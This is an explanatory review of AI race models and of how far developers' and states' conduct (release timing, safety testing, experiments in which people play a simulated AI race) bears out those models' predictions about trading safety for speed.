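# Do AI developers and states behave as race models predict? The evidence

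## What do race models predict that observation could confirm or refute?

An AI race is a competition to be the first to build a more powerful form of artificial intelligence (AI). Executives, officials and researchers use the phrase for the rivalry between the United States and China, and for the rivalry among frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The usual worry is that competitors who fear losing will drop precautions to move faster. Economists, political scientists and philosophers have formalized this worry in race models, which are mathematical models in which competitors choose between speed and safety while each tries to reach an AI goal first. These models make definite predictions about who will neglect safety and under what conditions, and there is now enough conduct by companies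 and governments to test those predictions.

Haste alone is little evidence for race models, because firms in ordinary markets hurry too. A developer that rushes out a product may only be competing for customers. A phone maker that launches a month late loses some sales but goes on selling phones, and if haste gives it a faulty battery, most of the damage falls on its own customers and reputation. Race models add a prize, meaning how much better off a competitor believes it would be if it won than if a rival did. They also add a harm that speed makes more likely and that falls on all the racers, whoever causes it. Economists' older models of patent races have the prize without the shared harm, and Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, say the common risk of disaster is what distinguishes their models from those.

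### The simplest race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a short model that later work on AI races often returns to. Each team has some capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, because safety takes time, money, staff or computing power that could have gone into speed. The team with the highest score builds the AI first. The outcome then depends only on the winner's safety level. The project succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster with probability 1 − s.

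A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0, no matter who causes the disaster. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how bad the team thinks that victory would be, from 0 (as good as its own) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

Now take two teams, and let both know that the leader's capability exceeds the follower's by D, the capability lead. Suppose the leader picks safety level s. The follower can still win, but only with a safety level just under s − D, and since its project then succeeds with about that probability, winning is worth about s − D to it. Or it can let the leader win. The leader's AI works with probability s, and the follower then gets 1 − e, so standing aside is worth (1 − e)s. The follower is indifferent when

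s − D = (1 − e)s, which gives s = D/e.

The leader chooses a safety level of D/e, or full safety if D/e is more than 1. If the leader chose a higher level, the follower would undercut it and win, and a lower level would add risk without any benefit to the leader.

| Lead (D) | Leader's safety when e = 0.5 | Leader's safety when e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

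With enmity at 0.5, a leader who is ahead by 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. The follower could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.1. If it lets the leader win instead, it gets half the value of a success that has a 0.2 chance of happening. Both options are worth about 0.1, so the follower has no reason to cut safety to win. A lead of 0.3 raises the leader's safety level to 0.6, and with a lead of 0.5 or more the leader can take every precaution. At full enmity, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of only 0.3.

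A team that goes from full safety to none gains exactly 1 on its score, so D measures the lead relative to the head start a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. If that head start were two months, a developer three months ahead would have no reason to skimp on safety at any level of enmity up to 1, while one two weeks ahead would be under real pressure to do so. Estimating D therefore requires knowing both the lead in months and how much time cutting corners saves.

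This model uses a single number, e, for both the prize and enmity. A team's own success is worth 1 to it and a rival's is worth 1 − e, so the team gains e if it wins instead of the rival. Later models separate the two, with good reason, since a company can want a market without thinking its rival's product would do great harm.

A leader that holds back further than D/e can lose the race and still lower the chance of disaster. Suppose enmity stays at 0.5 and the lead at 0.1, but the leader raises its safety from 0.2 to 0.4. The follower can now win with safety just under 0.3. That gives it a higher payoff than the 0.2 it would get by standing aside, so it races and wins. The chance of disaster still falls from 80% to about 70%, because the follower can win with more safety than the leader originally used.

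### Five predictions

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its level of precaution once, but they suggest that a longer race could produce the same result through a ratchet, with each team trimming its precautions a little in response to the others. This reading of the theory, combined with later models in which the danger of the technology can vary, makes five testable predictions.

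1. The smaller the lead, the less safety effort the leader makes. A developer that sees a rival draw near should shorten its tests, or move staff and computing power from safety to speed. Evidence against this would be a developer that knew its lead had shrunk and kept up its safety effort anyway, although cutting it would have saved enough time to matter.

2. Competitors answer speed with speed. After a shock, such as a rival's surprise launch, they should bring their own releases forward. If they keep to the schedules they already had, the prediction fails. (A technical advance that hurried everyone at once would look like success, so dates alone cannot settle the matter.)

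3. Rivals exploit restraint. When one developer delays or limits a model for safety reasons, without a binding agreement, the others should speed up to gain from it. Matching would count against this: rivals who could have gone ahead, and who held back as well.

4. Danger rises with enmity and with the number of contestants. Nobody can observe the probability of a catastrophe, so a test has to go through safety effort, which should be lower among hostile competitors than among friendly ones and should fall as new competitors enter. Equal or greater effort in the more hostile or more crowded field would tell against it.

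5. High perceived risk weakens racing. A competitor that comes to give catastrophe a higher probability should slow down. A developer that raised its own estimate and accelerated all the same, for a prize no larger than before, would be evidence against this.

In the model, a developer with a comfortable lead and mild enmity toward its rivals takes full precautions. Evidence that a developer was careful therefore can't refute the model unless we also know how far ahead the developer believed it was.

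### Leaders and laggards

The models disagree most about what a competitor does when it falls behind. In 1983 Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that a tiny head start can be enough to make a rival quit a patent race at the outset. In their example, research loses money if both firms continue until one makes the discovery. The firm with the head start will be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a rival. The follower foresees that it would have to quit then, so it quits immediately. This holds only if the follower cannot overtake the leader. Where research comes in stages, or firms learn of each other's progress with a delay, a follower may jump ahead. In those cases, nearly equal firms compete hard, while those far behind drop out.

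Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, thought this described real rivals poorly. When the company Celera Genomics challenged the public Human Genome Project in 1998, the project sped up and moved its target date from 2005 to 2003, but Celera, which had started as the underdog, still finished a draft first. In Doraszelski's model, firms accumulate knowledge that keeps improving their chances of discovery. A firm that has accumulated a lot can ease off, so the follower eventually works harder than the leader, and total effort need not peak when the two are level.

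Neither patent model includes safety. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, add it in a model of two states, each of which may deploy a new technology at once or wait until it understands the dangers. A state that deploys a more capable version is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too weak to win even by cutting corners, the laggard waits, and the shared risk rises when it catches up with the leader. This agrees with Armstrong and colleagues. But if enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it risks deploying at once, and catching up lowers the shared risk. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which examines the choice between racing towards superintelligence and pausing, starts from a similar contrast between a frontrunner that may pause from a position of strength and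 a laggard tempted to cut corners.

This competes with the first prediction. If the developers just behind the front skimp most on safety, and become more careful once they draw level, then Stafford and colleagues have the better model and the danger doesn't come from closeness by itself. A study of only the leader's conduct could then miss the most dangerous racer. The two models agree about enmity. Stafford and colleagues found that more enmity either raises the risk or has no effect on it.

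### When restraint can hold

The third and fifth predictions are linked, because how rivals treat restraint depends on how much danger they see. Fudenberg and Koh derive this link in a model of two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or institutions, rises at a steady rate that is slower than a firm's full speed. There is no risk of disaster unless the more advanced firm goes above the threshold, in which case both firms risk one that would permanently end their profits. Firms that are equally advanced can either race, developing at full speed forever, or pace, advancing only as fast as the threshold rises.

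In the model, what firms do depends on how fast safety advances (g, as a fraction of full speed), how much a firm's own progress raises its profit (α), and how much its rival's progress lowers that profit (β). Fudenberg and Koh summarize the danger of racing as one rate, the effective hazard, and compare it with two cutoffs.

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting pacing is not. Even two firms that trusted each other completely would earn more by racing.
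- Between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Each firm does best to race against a committed racer and to pace with a rival that paces.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not, because a firm gains by slowing for a while even against a rival that never slows.

With α = 2, β = 1 and safety advancing at half of full speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. In a worked example with a hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows down until a committed racer catches up earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. That loss of about 1.5% is enough to keep the race going, though from a level start both firms would prefer that they both pace.

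The theory is hard to test in the middle zone, where both racing and restraint are consistent with the model. The model does rule out all-out racing between firms that both put the danger above the upper cutoff, and lasting restraint between firms that put it below the lower one. The third prediction is also hard to test. In the pacing equilibrium, a follower runs at full speed until it catches up, and the leader may wait for it. If a rival speeds up after the leader pauses, that therefore does not prove it is exploiting the pause. Observers also need to see what the rival does once it has caught up.

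Other models also express the fifth prediction as thresholds, but at different levels. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) modelled a population of developers who copy whatever strategy has been successful. Unsafe developers move faster by a factor s (here a speed, no longer a safety level) but risk a ruinous setback. When the prize is large and close, everyone would be better off with safe development once the risk of a setback passes 1 − 1/s, yet developers adopt it only above 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, everyone would gain from safety but most developers choose speed. If the prize is many steps away, safe strategies do well at risks where they would lose a short race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a related game. For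 players who never change their strategy, only unsafe play is stable below a risk of about 51.5%, only safe play is stable above about 92%, and both are stable in between.

These percentages are based on invented payoffs and are not forecasts. They do suggest that even a perceived risk that sounds appalling, such as 20%, may be too low to stop a race. The fifth prediction is therefore weaker than it looks, because a developer that believes the danger is serious and races anyway may be doing just what the models imply. It is better to test whether a developer's behaviour changes after a large change in its beliefs about the danger.

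A further difficulty is that developers may want to stop but be unable to. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said publicly that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from those remarks and models firms that cannot restart once they stop. When risk is high, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival does. If firms see each other's decisions immediately and each knows the other is rational, the race ends at a definite point. If news of a stop travels too slowly, racing for ever can be self-sustaining. If each firm thinks it likely enough that its rival will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Hassabis's and Amodei's remarks fit this account, but making them required no sacrifice. A stop that rivals could verify, and their response to it, would be much better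 evidence.

The size of the prize may determine whether rivals exploit restraint or match it. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled N labs that each hold a stake of their own, B, and compete for a commercial prize, Π. When one lab slows a little, the others' odds of winning the prize improve. If the prize is large compared with the stake, they already have much of what further speed could win them, so they slow too. If it is small, they speed up. The dividing line is Π/B = N(N − 2). With two labs, any prize makes the rival slow down. With three labs, the prize must be more than three times the stake, and with four, more than eight times. In this model, a bigger prize does not always make restraint harder, and evidence from a race between two states may not carry over to one among several companies.

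### Crowds, safety budgets and secrets

Many modellers, though not all, find that more contestants mean more danger. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, if teams have random capabilities between 0 and 1, know one another's strength and have full enmity, the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Halving the enmity between two teams lowers the chance to 42%. But if each team knows only its own strength, and skill counts for much more than risk-taking, extra teams make the race safer, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that had to take large risks. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that dividing an industry among more firms racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI) moves its resources from safety to speed. Past a critical number, firms race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value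 for them. Gan finds that if every new lab brings its own hazard, each lab may slow down as the field grows while total risk still rises. Evidence that individual developers had become more careful in a crowded field would therefore weaken the fourth prediction but not refute it.

Safety budgets can mislead in a similar way. In Gan's illustrative scenario, labs divide their computing power among customers, capability research and safety. When every lab has to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, the labs also raise capability research from 50% to 75%, taking the computing power from customers. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%, but the extra capability research offsets some of the safety benefit. Stafford and colleagues found that making a technology safer can even raise the overall risk, because states may deploy versions they would otherwise have left alone. Fudenberg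 and Koh expect faster safety progress to favour pacing. To choose between these views, observers need to measure both safety and speed, since safety budgets can grow while the race gets faster.

Modellers also disagree about whether a race becomes more dangerous when competitors know each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that it does. With two teams, full enmity and the same range of capabilities as before, the chance of disaster is 50% when neither team knows either team's capability, even its own, and 67% when both teams know both. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that states compete less when they learn they are far apart, but sharply reduce their precautions when they learn they are close. On balance, public information was safer than private information, except where a small advantage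 in performance nearly guarantees victory.

For Fudenberg and Koh, the danger comes from AI models that a company has built but not yet deployed. If rivals see a new model only when its maker deploys it, a firm that abandons pacing can advance at full speed unseen for the whole lag between development and deployment. If safety advances at half of full speed and the lag is six months, that firm gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress before anyone can react. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing therefore survives only if the lag is short enough, and outside evaluators who track internal models could help sustain it. In *Racing to Ruin*, however, somewhat faster detection can undo an early stop at intermediate levels of trust, because each firm would rather wait to see its rival stop first.

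## How can a race be told apart from ordinary competition?

A company that sells access to an AI model has reason to hurry even if nobody there thinks about catastrophe. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) tracked weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software makers can switch between developers' models with almost no effort. The median frontier model lost half of its revenue share within twelve weeks of its launch period and about 96% within a year. Newer models from rivals took roughly four fifths of the lost share. Large companies with negotiated contracts probably switch more slowly than OpenRouter's customers, who are unusually free to leave. But a developer that releases nothing new in this market loses most of its revenue share within months, which is reason enough to release often.

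Thin safety testing can also have an ordinary commercial cause. In Zhang and colleagues' model of release timing, each release has a fixed cost, including evaluation and safety work, and a developer releases more often when that cost falls. The model includes no disaster that would harm everyone and no prize beyond sales. So even if developers hurried and tested less, race models would not be the only explanation.

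The predictions about enmity and perceived risk are better tests of whether developers are in a race or in ordinary competition. An ordinary firm has no reason to react more strongly to a rival it fears than to an equally strong one it trusts, or to slow down for a danger that doesn't affect its own customers or legal liability. Most available research designs test only whether developers react to one another at all.

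### Reaction functions

The most direct design is to estimate a reaction function, an equation that gives one competitor's action as a response to another's. A simple version is

A(t) = a + b × B(t − 1) + c × X(t) + error.

Here A(t) is what developer A does this quarter, such as the number of days it spends testing a model. B(t − 1) is what its rival did last quarter, and X(t) stands for conditions that both share, such as the price of computing power. The coefficient b measures how strongly A reacts to B. If b is 0.5 and B cuts its testing by ten days, A cuts its own by five the next quarter. This method works well in a laboratory, where the experimenter controls the shared conditions. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* includes a regression of this kind on players' moves.

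Outside the laboratory, common causes can look like a reaction. New chips speed up everyone who can buy them, a published training method helps all who read it, and several companies may time announcements for the same conference. Suppose two developers ignore each other. Half of the variation in each one's pace comes from shared technical progress and half from its own luck, and 80% of the shared part carries over from one quarter to the next. A regression that leaves out the shared part will give b = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, although the true reaction is zero. Researchers can add a separate constant for each quarter to remove effects that are equal for all developers, but this doesn't fully remove unequal effects, such as those of a new chip that most helps the company that can afford the most chips.

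Two-way influence also biases the estimate. Suppose each developer raises its speed by 0.3 for every unit of the other's speed in the same quarter, and the other influences on their speeds are independent and equally variable. Regressing one developer's speed on the other's then gives 2 × 0.3/(1 + 0.3²), or about 0.55, nearly double the true reaction. Using the rival's earlier action helps only if developers don't foresee each other's plans, but launches often leak. If A hears that B will launch in May and hurries its own model out in April, B will appear to have reacted to A.

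Researchers also have no agreed measure of safety effort to put in the equation. They could count days of testing, staff, computing power or the number of tests, but these can move in opposite directions. A developer that automates its tests might run ten times as many in half as many days.

Speed is easier to measure. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses an archive of test results from the research group Epoch AI to calculate how often eight developers improve on their own best scores. It leaves out tests that the leading models have mastered, and tests on which developers submit minor variants much faster than they release new models. The measure still captures only published progress. If companies develop strong models well before they deploy them, as Fudenberg and Koh assume in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a developer may have reacted to its rival long before the public data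 show any change.

### How often launches coincide by chance

Launch dates are easy to collect and easy to over-interpret. Suppose that a developer's rivals together make 30 major releases a year, at random times. In the 7 days after a given launch, the average number of rival releases is 30 × 7/365, or about 0.58. The chance of at least one is

1 − exp(−30 × 7/365) ≈ 44%.

So a rival release in the same week is weak evidence by itself. The window and the definition of a major release make a large difference:

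| Rival releases per year | Chance of one within 2 days | Within 7 days | Within 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 6% | 19% | 34% |
| 30 | 15% | 44% | 68% |
| 60 | 28% | 68% | 90% |

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, predicts that competing developers will release at nearly the same time, and treats four launches by xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2025 as striking confirmation. Qi places them within six days, but the dates listed run from the 12th to the 24th. If the industry made 30 releases a year at random times, about 8% of them, or roughly two a year, would be followed by at least three others within 12 days, although clusters involving four different companies would be rarer. Choosing a cluster after seeing the release dates weakens the evidence further.

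Clustering would not favour race models in any case, because ordinary competition can predict either clustered or spaced-out releases. The firms in Qi's model hurry because the first to release gets a larger market share, and they ignore the harm to the public. Zhang and colleagues also model purely commercial rivals, but in the equilibria they found, two developers never release in the same month.

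Launches bunch together more than they would if they were random. On Zhang and colleagues' figures, developers release an average of 0.54 models in the top quarter of capability a week, or about 28 a year. If these releases came at random, about 42% of weeks would have at least one, but only 24% do. Rivalry might explain this, but so might developers launching several versions of a model on the same day. A fair test would count those versions as one launch and allow for busy seasons.

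### Before and after a launch

An event study compares behaviour just before and after a dated event with what a researcher would have expected without it. It assumes that nothing else important happened at the time and that nobody adjusted in advance. Several economists have built calendars of AI releases that such a study could use. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) covers 47 releases, dated from developers' own announcements where possible. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) has separate calendars for frontier and non-frontier models. The choice of calendar could change the result, because this paper lists xAI's Grok 4 as non-frontier, whereas *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* counts xAI among five developers that have held the frontier at some point since 2023.

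A worse problem is that the industry has almost no quiet periods to compare with. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's revenue share fell by about 23% on average in the four weeks after a rival released something comparable, and by about 21% in four-week windows with no comparable release nearby. This small difference is weak evidence that a rival's launch hardly matters. The weeks before one launch usually also followed another launch, so there were only 310 quiet windows, against more than 9,000 cases of a model facing a rival release. Most of the quiet windows belonged to models far from the frontier.

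Zhang and colleagues therefore base their case on which models gained the share that others lost. Someone studying safety testing would face the same crowded calendar but could not use this method, because when one developer drops a day of testing, no other developer gains it.

### Shocks that miss some developers

A difference-in-differences study adds a comparison group. Suppose a rival launches a strong coding model. Developer A, which sells mostly to programmers, then cuts its testing from 60 days to 40, while developer B, which sells mostly to hospitals, cuts its testing from 50 days to 45. A's cut is 15 days larger than B's, and the researcher attributes those 15 days to the launch, assuming that without the launch both developers' testing times would have changed by the same amount.

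The testing periods could come from system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model and its safety tests, when those cards give dates. Exposure to rivals differs by use. On OpenRouter, a frontier model's share of programming work halves in about nine weeks, while its share of translation does not shrink over its first year. But the main developers sell general-purpose models to everyone, so B would face some of the pressure too, and the comparison would understate the effect.

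With so few developers, it is also hard to rule out luck. If a shock hits one of five developers and that one then cuts its testing the most, the chance of this happening by luck is one in five. If a shock hits two of six and those two make the largest cuts, the chance is one in fifteen. Neither result meets the usual standard of one in twenty, however large the cuts are.

The ideal shock affects some competitors but not others, for reasons unrelated to their own plans. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) studies an example from computer security. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is good at finding software flaws. Outside researchers who hunt for such flaws got no access, but those who had been searching these companies' code suddenly faced a powerful competitor. The study compares researchers by how much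 they had worked on that code.

American export controls on advanced chips might help test whether AI developers are racing, because they restrict Chinese developers directly but affect American ones mostly by holding back their rivals. A researcher could check whether American companies with close Chinese competitors slowed down afterwards. But the controls may also have changed how hostile each side thought the other was, which would make the result harder to interpret.

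Even when a shock is conspicuous, a claim that it changed developers' conduct needs to be checked by running the same calculation for dates when nothing special happened. Zhang and colleagues tried to use DeepSeek's cheap models of January 2025 to estimate how prices affect demand, and at first the method seemed to work. But when they repeated the calculation for every eight-week window in their data, all 26 windows gave a similarly strong signal, and the estimate for the DeepSeek window fell in the middle. The method was picking up lasting price differences between models rather than an effect of DeepSeek's models.

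### Internal documents

In process tracing, a researcher reconstructs one decision from memos, messages and testimony, and asks which explanation fits the order of events. The method works even when there are few developers to study, but it assumes that the record is fairly complete and that the people who wrote it had no strong reason to mislead. For AI companies, the record includes court filings, leaks, accounts by former staff and successive versions of safety policies.

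Qi cites two episodes that show how hard such material is to interpret. In December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "Code Red" after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important tests, and moved resources away from planned products. OpenAI was reacting to a rival, but any firm might do the same. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause if its safety measures lagged behind its models' capabilities. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that holding back alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals carried on. This is much closer to the reasoning in a race model, but a company loosening a promise has an obvious interest in pointing to its competitors.

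A private message written before a decision, proposing to shorten a test because a rival was about to launch, would be far stronger evidence of a race. Even then, the available evidence would be skewed, because lawsuits and leaks tend to expose conflicts, and people rarely leak memos showing that a developer expected a rival's launch and kept to its own schedule.

### Rushed science

Researchers have found clearer evidence in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and compete to publish first. They deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, which records dates and objective measures of quality. Hill and Stein (2025) used these records in *Race to the Bottom* to study 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind.

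They expected the most promising proteins to attract the most rivals. To measure a protein's potential, they predicted how often other scientists would cite the work, using only what a scientist could have known beforehand, such as the organism and the number of earlier papers on the protein. Their quality index combines the level of detail in the experimental data, how well the finished structure fits data held back for checking, and the share of implausible bond angles. They measured speed as the time from collecting the X-ray data to depositing the structure. This leaves out growing the crystals, which can take longest.

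Hill and Stein found that proteins at the 90th percentile of potential were about 4 percentage points more likely than those at the 10th to be the subject of a race between teams, from a base of about 6%. Scientists also finished the structures of the high-potential proteins about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of those structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Important proteins might be harder to work on, but controlling for their size and complexity reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth. Hill and Stein also compared other scientists with structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose mission is to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists, so they have less reason to fear being beaten to a result. The quality of their structures also fell as the proteins'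 potential rose, but less steeply. The difference between the two slopes implies that competition shortened work on high-potential proteins by more than four months and lowered its quality by 0.4 standard deviations. This assumes that any hidden difficulty affects both groups alike. If the genomics groups also compete a little, the true effect is larger.

When Hill and Stein compared protein structures that had been in an actual race with those that had not, the difference in quality was close to zero. This comparison missed the effect of competition because scientists respond to the rivals they fear, and whether a second team later turns up is a poor guide to that fear. Hill and Stein therefore used whether a protein was human as a proxy for expected competition, since human proteins matter more for medicine. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, and this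 was associated with two months' less work and a fall in quality of 0.2 standard deviations. That is a large effect for a small difference in the chance of a race, and the estimate is right only if human proteins differ in quality solely because of competition. The same measurement problem applies to AI, where a count of rival launches may be a poor measure of the threat a developer perceived when it set its schedule.

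In an experiment, Hill and Stein also asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project. Some were told that a rival team was almost certainly working on something similar, and they expected to finish in 11 months. Others were told that there was probably no rival, and they expected to take 17 months. The first group's score for planned quality checks was only 3.4% lower. These are stated intentions, but they suggest that a shorter schedule does not always mean a proportionate loss of care.

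Being beaten in such a race hurts scientists less than its intensity suggests. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), Hill and Stein found that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6% less likely to publish, though they also received less attention. Scientists may therefore rush for a fairly modest prize, even when there is no risk of a shared catastrophe. Finding that AI developers also rush would fit the older models of patent races as well as it fits models of AI races. Race models are also about failures that nobody can correct afterwards, whereas later teams of scientists recovered most of the lost quality by redoing poor structures, at a cost that Hill and Stein put at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971.

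### Drug companies and armies

Economists have tested few innovation races with real data. Hill and Stein name three exceptions, including a 1994 study in which Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson examined research programmes inside large drug companies. If the companies had been racing, each should have responded to its rivals' spending. But their investments were only weakly correlated, and scientific opportunity and lasting differences between the firms explained them better than rivals' spending did.

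In the much older literature on arms races, Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and meteorologist, proposed that a state's arms spending rises with its rival's, falls with the burden of its own, and depends on a fixed level of grievance. Researchers have estimated versions of his equations for pairs such as the United States and the Soviet Union, or India and Pakistan, and the results often change with the period and the exact equation. The main lesson is that military budgets closely follow their own past, because of long contracts and bureaucratic habit. Two budgets that both grow steadily will be correlated even if neither government pays attention to the other. Spending on AI has grown at most of the large developers at once, so it is easy to mistake parallel growth for a reaction to rivals.

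### Tests on AI developers themselves

A search of arXiv for 2025 and 2026 found no statistical test of whether one AI developer's speed or safety effort responds to a rival's. The search did not cover SSRN or the National Bureau of Economic Research's working papers, where economists often publish first.

Zhang and colleagues come closest to telling a race apart from ordinary competition. Anthropic had the largest revenue on OpenRouter in 106 of the 116 weeks they examined. It made 8 of the 30 frontier releases in that period, a median of one week after a rival's frontier release. If the rivals' 22 releases had been scattered at random over the period, the median gap would have been about three and a half weeks. The observed gap is also shorter than the one to two months in the commercial model when releases are cheap.

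Eight releases are too few to rule out chance, especially with dates recorded by the week, and shared technical progress could have led developers to finish their models at about the same time. A developer cannot train a frontier model in a week, so a rival's launch could at most have changed the release date of a model that was nearly ready. Zhang and colleagues did not measure safety testing, so their data cannot show whether Anthropic cut any of it to release sooner.

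## What do people do when they play an AI race in an experiment?

Outsiders rarely see an AI developer choose between speed and safety, but in an experiment, researchers can set the prize and the risk and record every choice. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports that people in earlier tournament experiments often took bigger risks when they had little chance of winning or when the winner took most of the reward. Few earlier experiments used a repeated race in which hurrying adds to a player's own danger. The closest example the paper cites is a patent-race experiment that Daniel Zizzo published in 2002.

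### The game

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online and paired them up as companies racing for "technological supremacy". In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so players didn't know which round would be the last.

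Playing Unsafe also earned more points in every round, 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them. But a winner, unlike a loser, could suffer a setback and lose every point from the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had played Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

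The average points for players who never change their strategy show what is at stake:

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against always Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 |

A player who stays Safe against a rival who is always Unsafe gets about 5 points in all three groups.

### The planned tests

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses before collecting data, so they could not pick them to fit the results. The data supported neither of the two main hypotheses. They expected people facing a maximum risk of 90% to play Safe more often than people facing 60%, but both groups played Unsafe about 56% of the time. The groups were large enough that a real difference of ten percentage points is unlikely. The researchers also expected people who were more willing to take risks to play Unsafe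 more often. They measured this willingness by having each participant choose one of six gambles, ranging from a sure payment to a coin toss between 2 and 70 points, but the choice did not predict how people played the race.

The researchers added the 10% group after seeing that people were not playing as their model predicted. This group played Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from the other groups is statistically significant in a direct comparison, but not in regressions that adjust for age, sex and nationality and account for paired players influencing each other. Nationality could matter because the researchers recruited the three groups at different times, and South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but 23% of the 60% group.

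People played the same way when the maximum risk was 60% as when it was 90%, even though the higher risk cuts the payoff when both players are always Unsafe from 27 points to 7. This is hard to reconcile with models in which players weigh risk exactly. Fernández Domingos and Han also modelled a population that imitates successful strategies, including strategies that copy the rival's last move. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, reconstructed that model and found that it predicts 99% Unsafe play at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. People were much more careful than the model predicts at the lower two levels and much less careful at the highest. The model comes close to their behaviour only if success has little influence on which strategies spread.

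The null result is consistent with some models. If players could only be always Safe or always Unsafe, both habits would be stable at 60% and at 90% risk, so the higher risk need not change how people play. A winner who played Unsafe at the average rate also had a 34% chance of a setback in one group and 51% in the other, so the risks people ran were closer together than the 60% and 90% labels suggest.

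### What the researchers found afterwards

Fernández Domingos and Han found no support for their hypotheses, so they looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 participants. The clearest was that people tended to play Unsafe after their rival had. Among players who had just played Safe themselves, a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8 (a coefficient of about 0.61 in the fullest regression). That would raise a 50% chance of playing Unsafe to about 65%.

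The evidence that falling behind leads to Unsafe play is weaker, despite the paper's title. When both players had just chosen Safe, being a step behind raised the odds of Unsafe play by about a third. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048) when the regression includes each player's first move, and not significant (p = 0.113) without it. Among players who had just played Unsafe, those further ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to do so again. Cause and effect are hard to separate here, because playing Unsafe is also how players get ahead.

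These findings are exploratory, meaning that the researchers chose what to look at after seeing the data, and checking enough patterns will turn up some by chance. The fullest regression has seven terms for the players' previous moves and positions. If none of them mattered and they were independent, there would still be a 30% chance of at least one p-value below the usual 0.05 threshold. A simple correction multiplies each p-value by seven. The p-value for the effect of the rival's move rises from 0.002 to 0.014, which is still below the threshold, but the p-value for the effect of being behind rises from 0.048 to 0.34.

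Even the estimated effect of the rival's move depends on the method. The regression that Fernández Domingos and Han planned in advance allows each pair its own baseline level of Unsafe play, and it gives an odds ratio of only about 1.3 (p = 0.057). That method may hide part of a real response, since two players who copy each other raise their pair's baseline. Pham and colleagues repeated the fullest regression on the public data and matched its main coefficients to within 0.002, which rules out a calculation error, but testing whether the effect recurs would require new participants. A better test would have people play against a computer that moves at random, so that the player's earlier moves could not influence the rival's.

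### How the predictions fare

The best-supported prediction is that competitors move fast when their rivals do. This behavior isn't specific to races, though, because people also copy each other's moves in repeated games with no finishing line.

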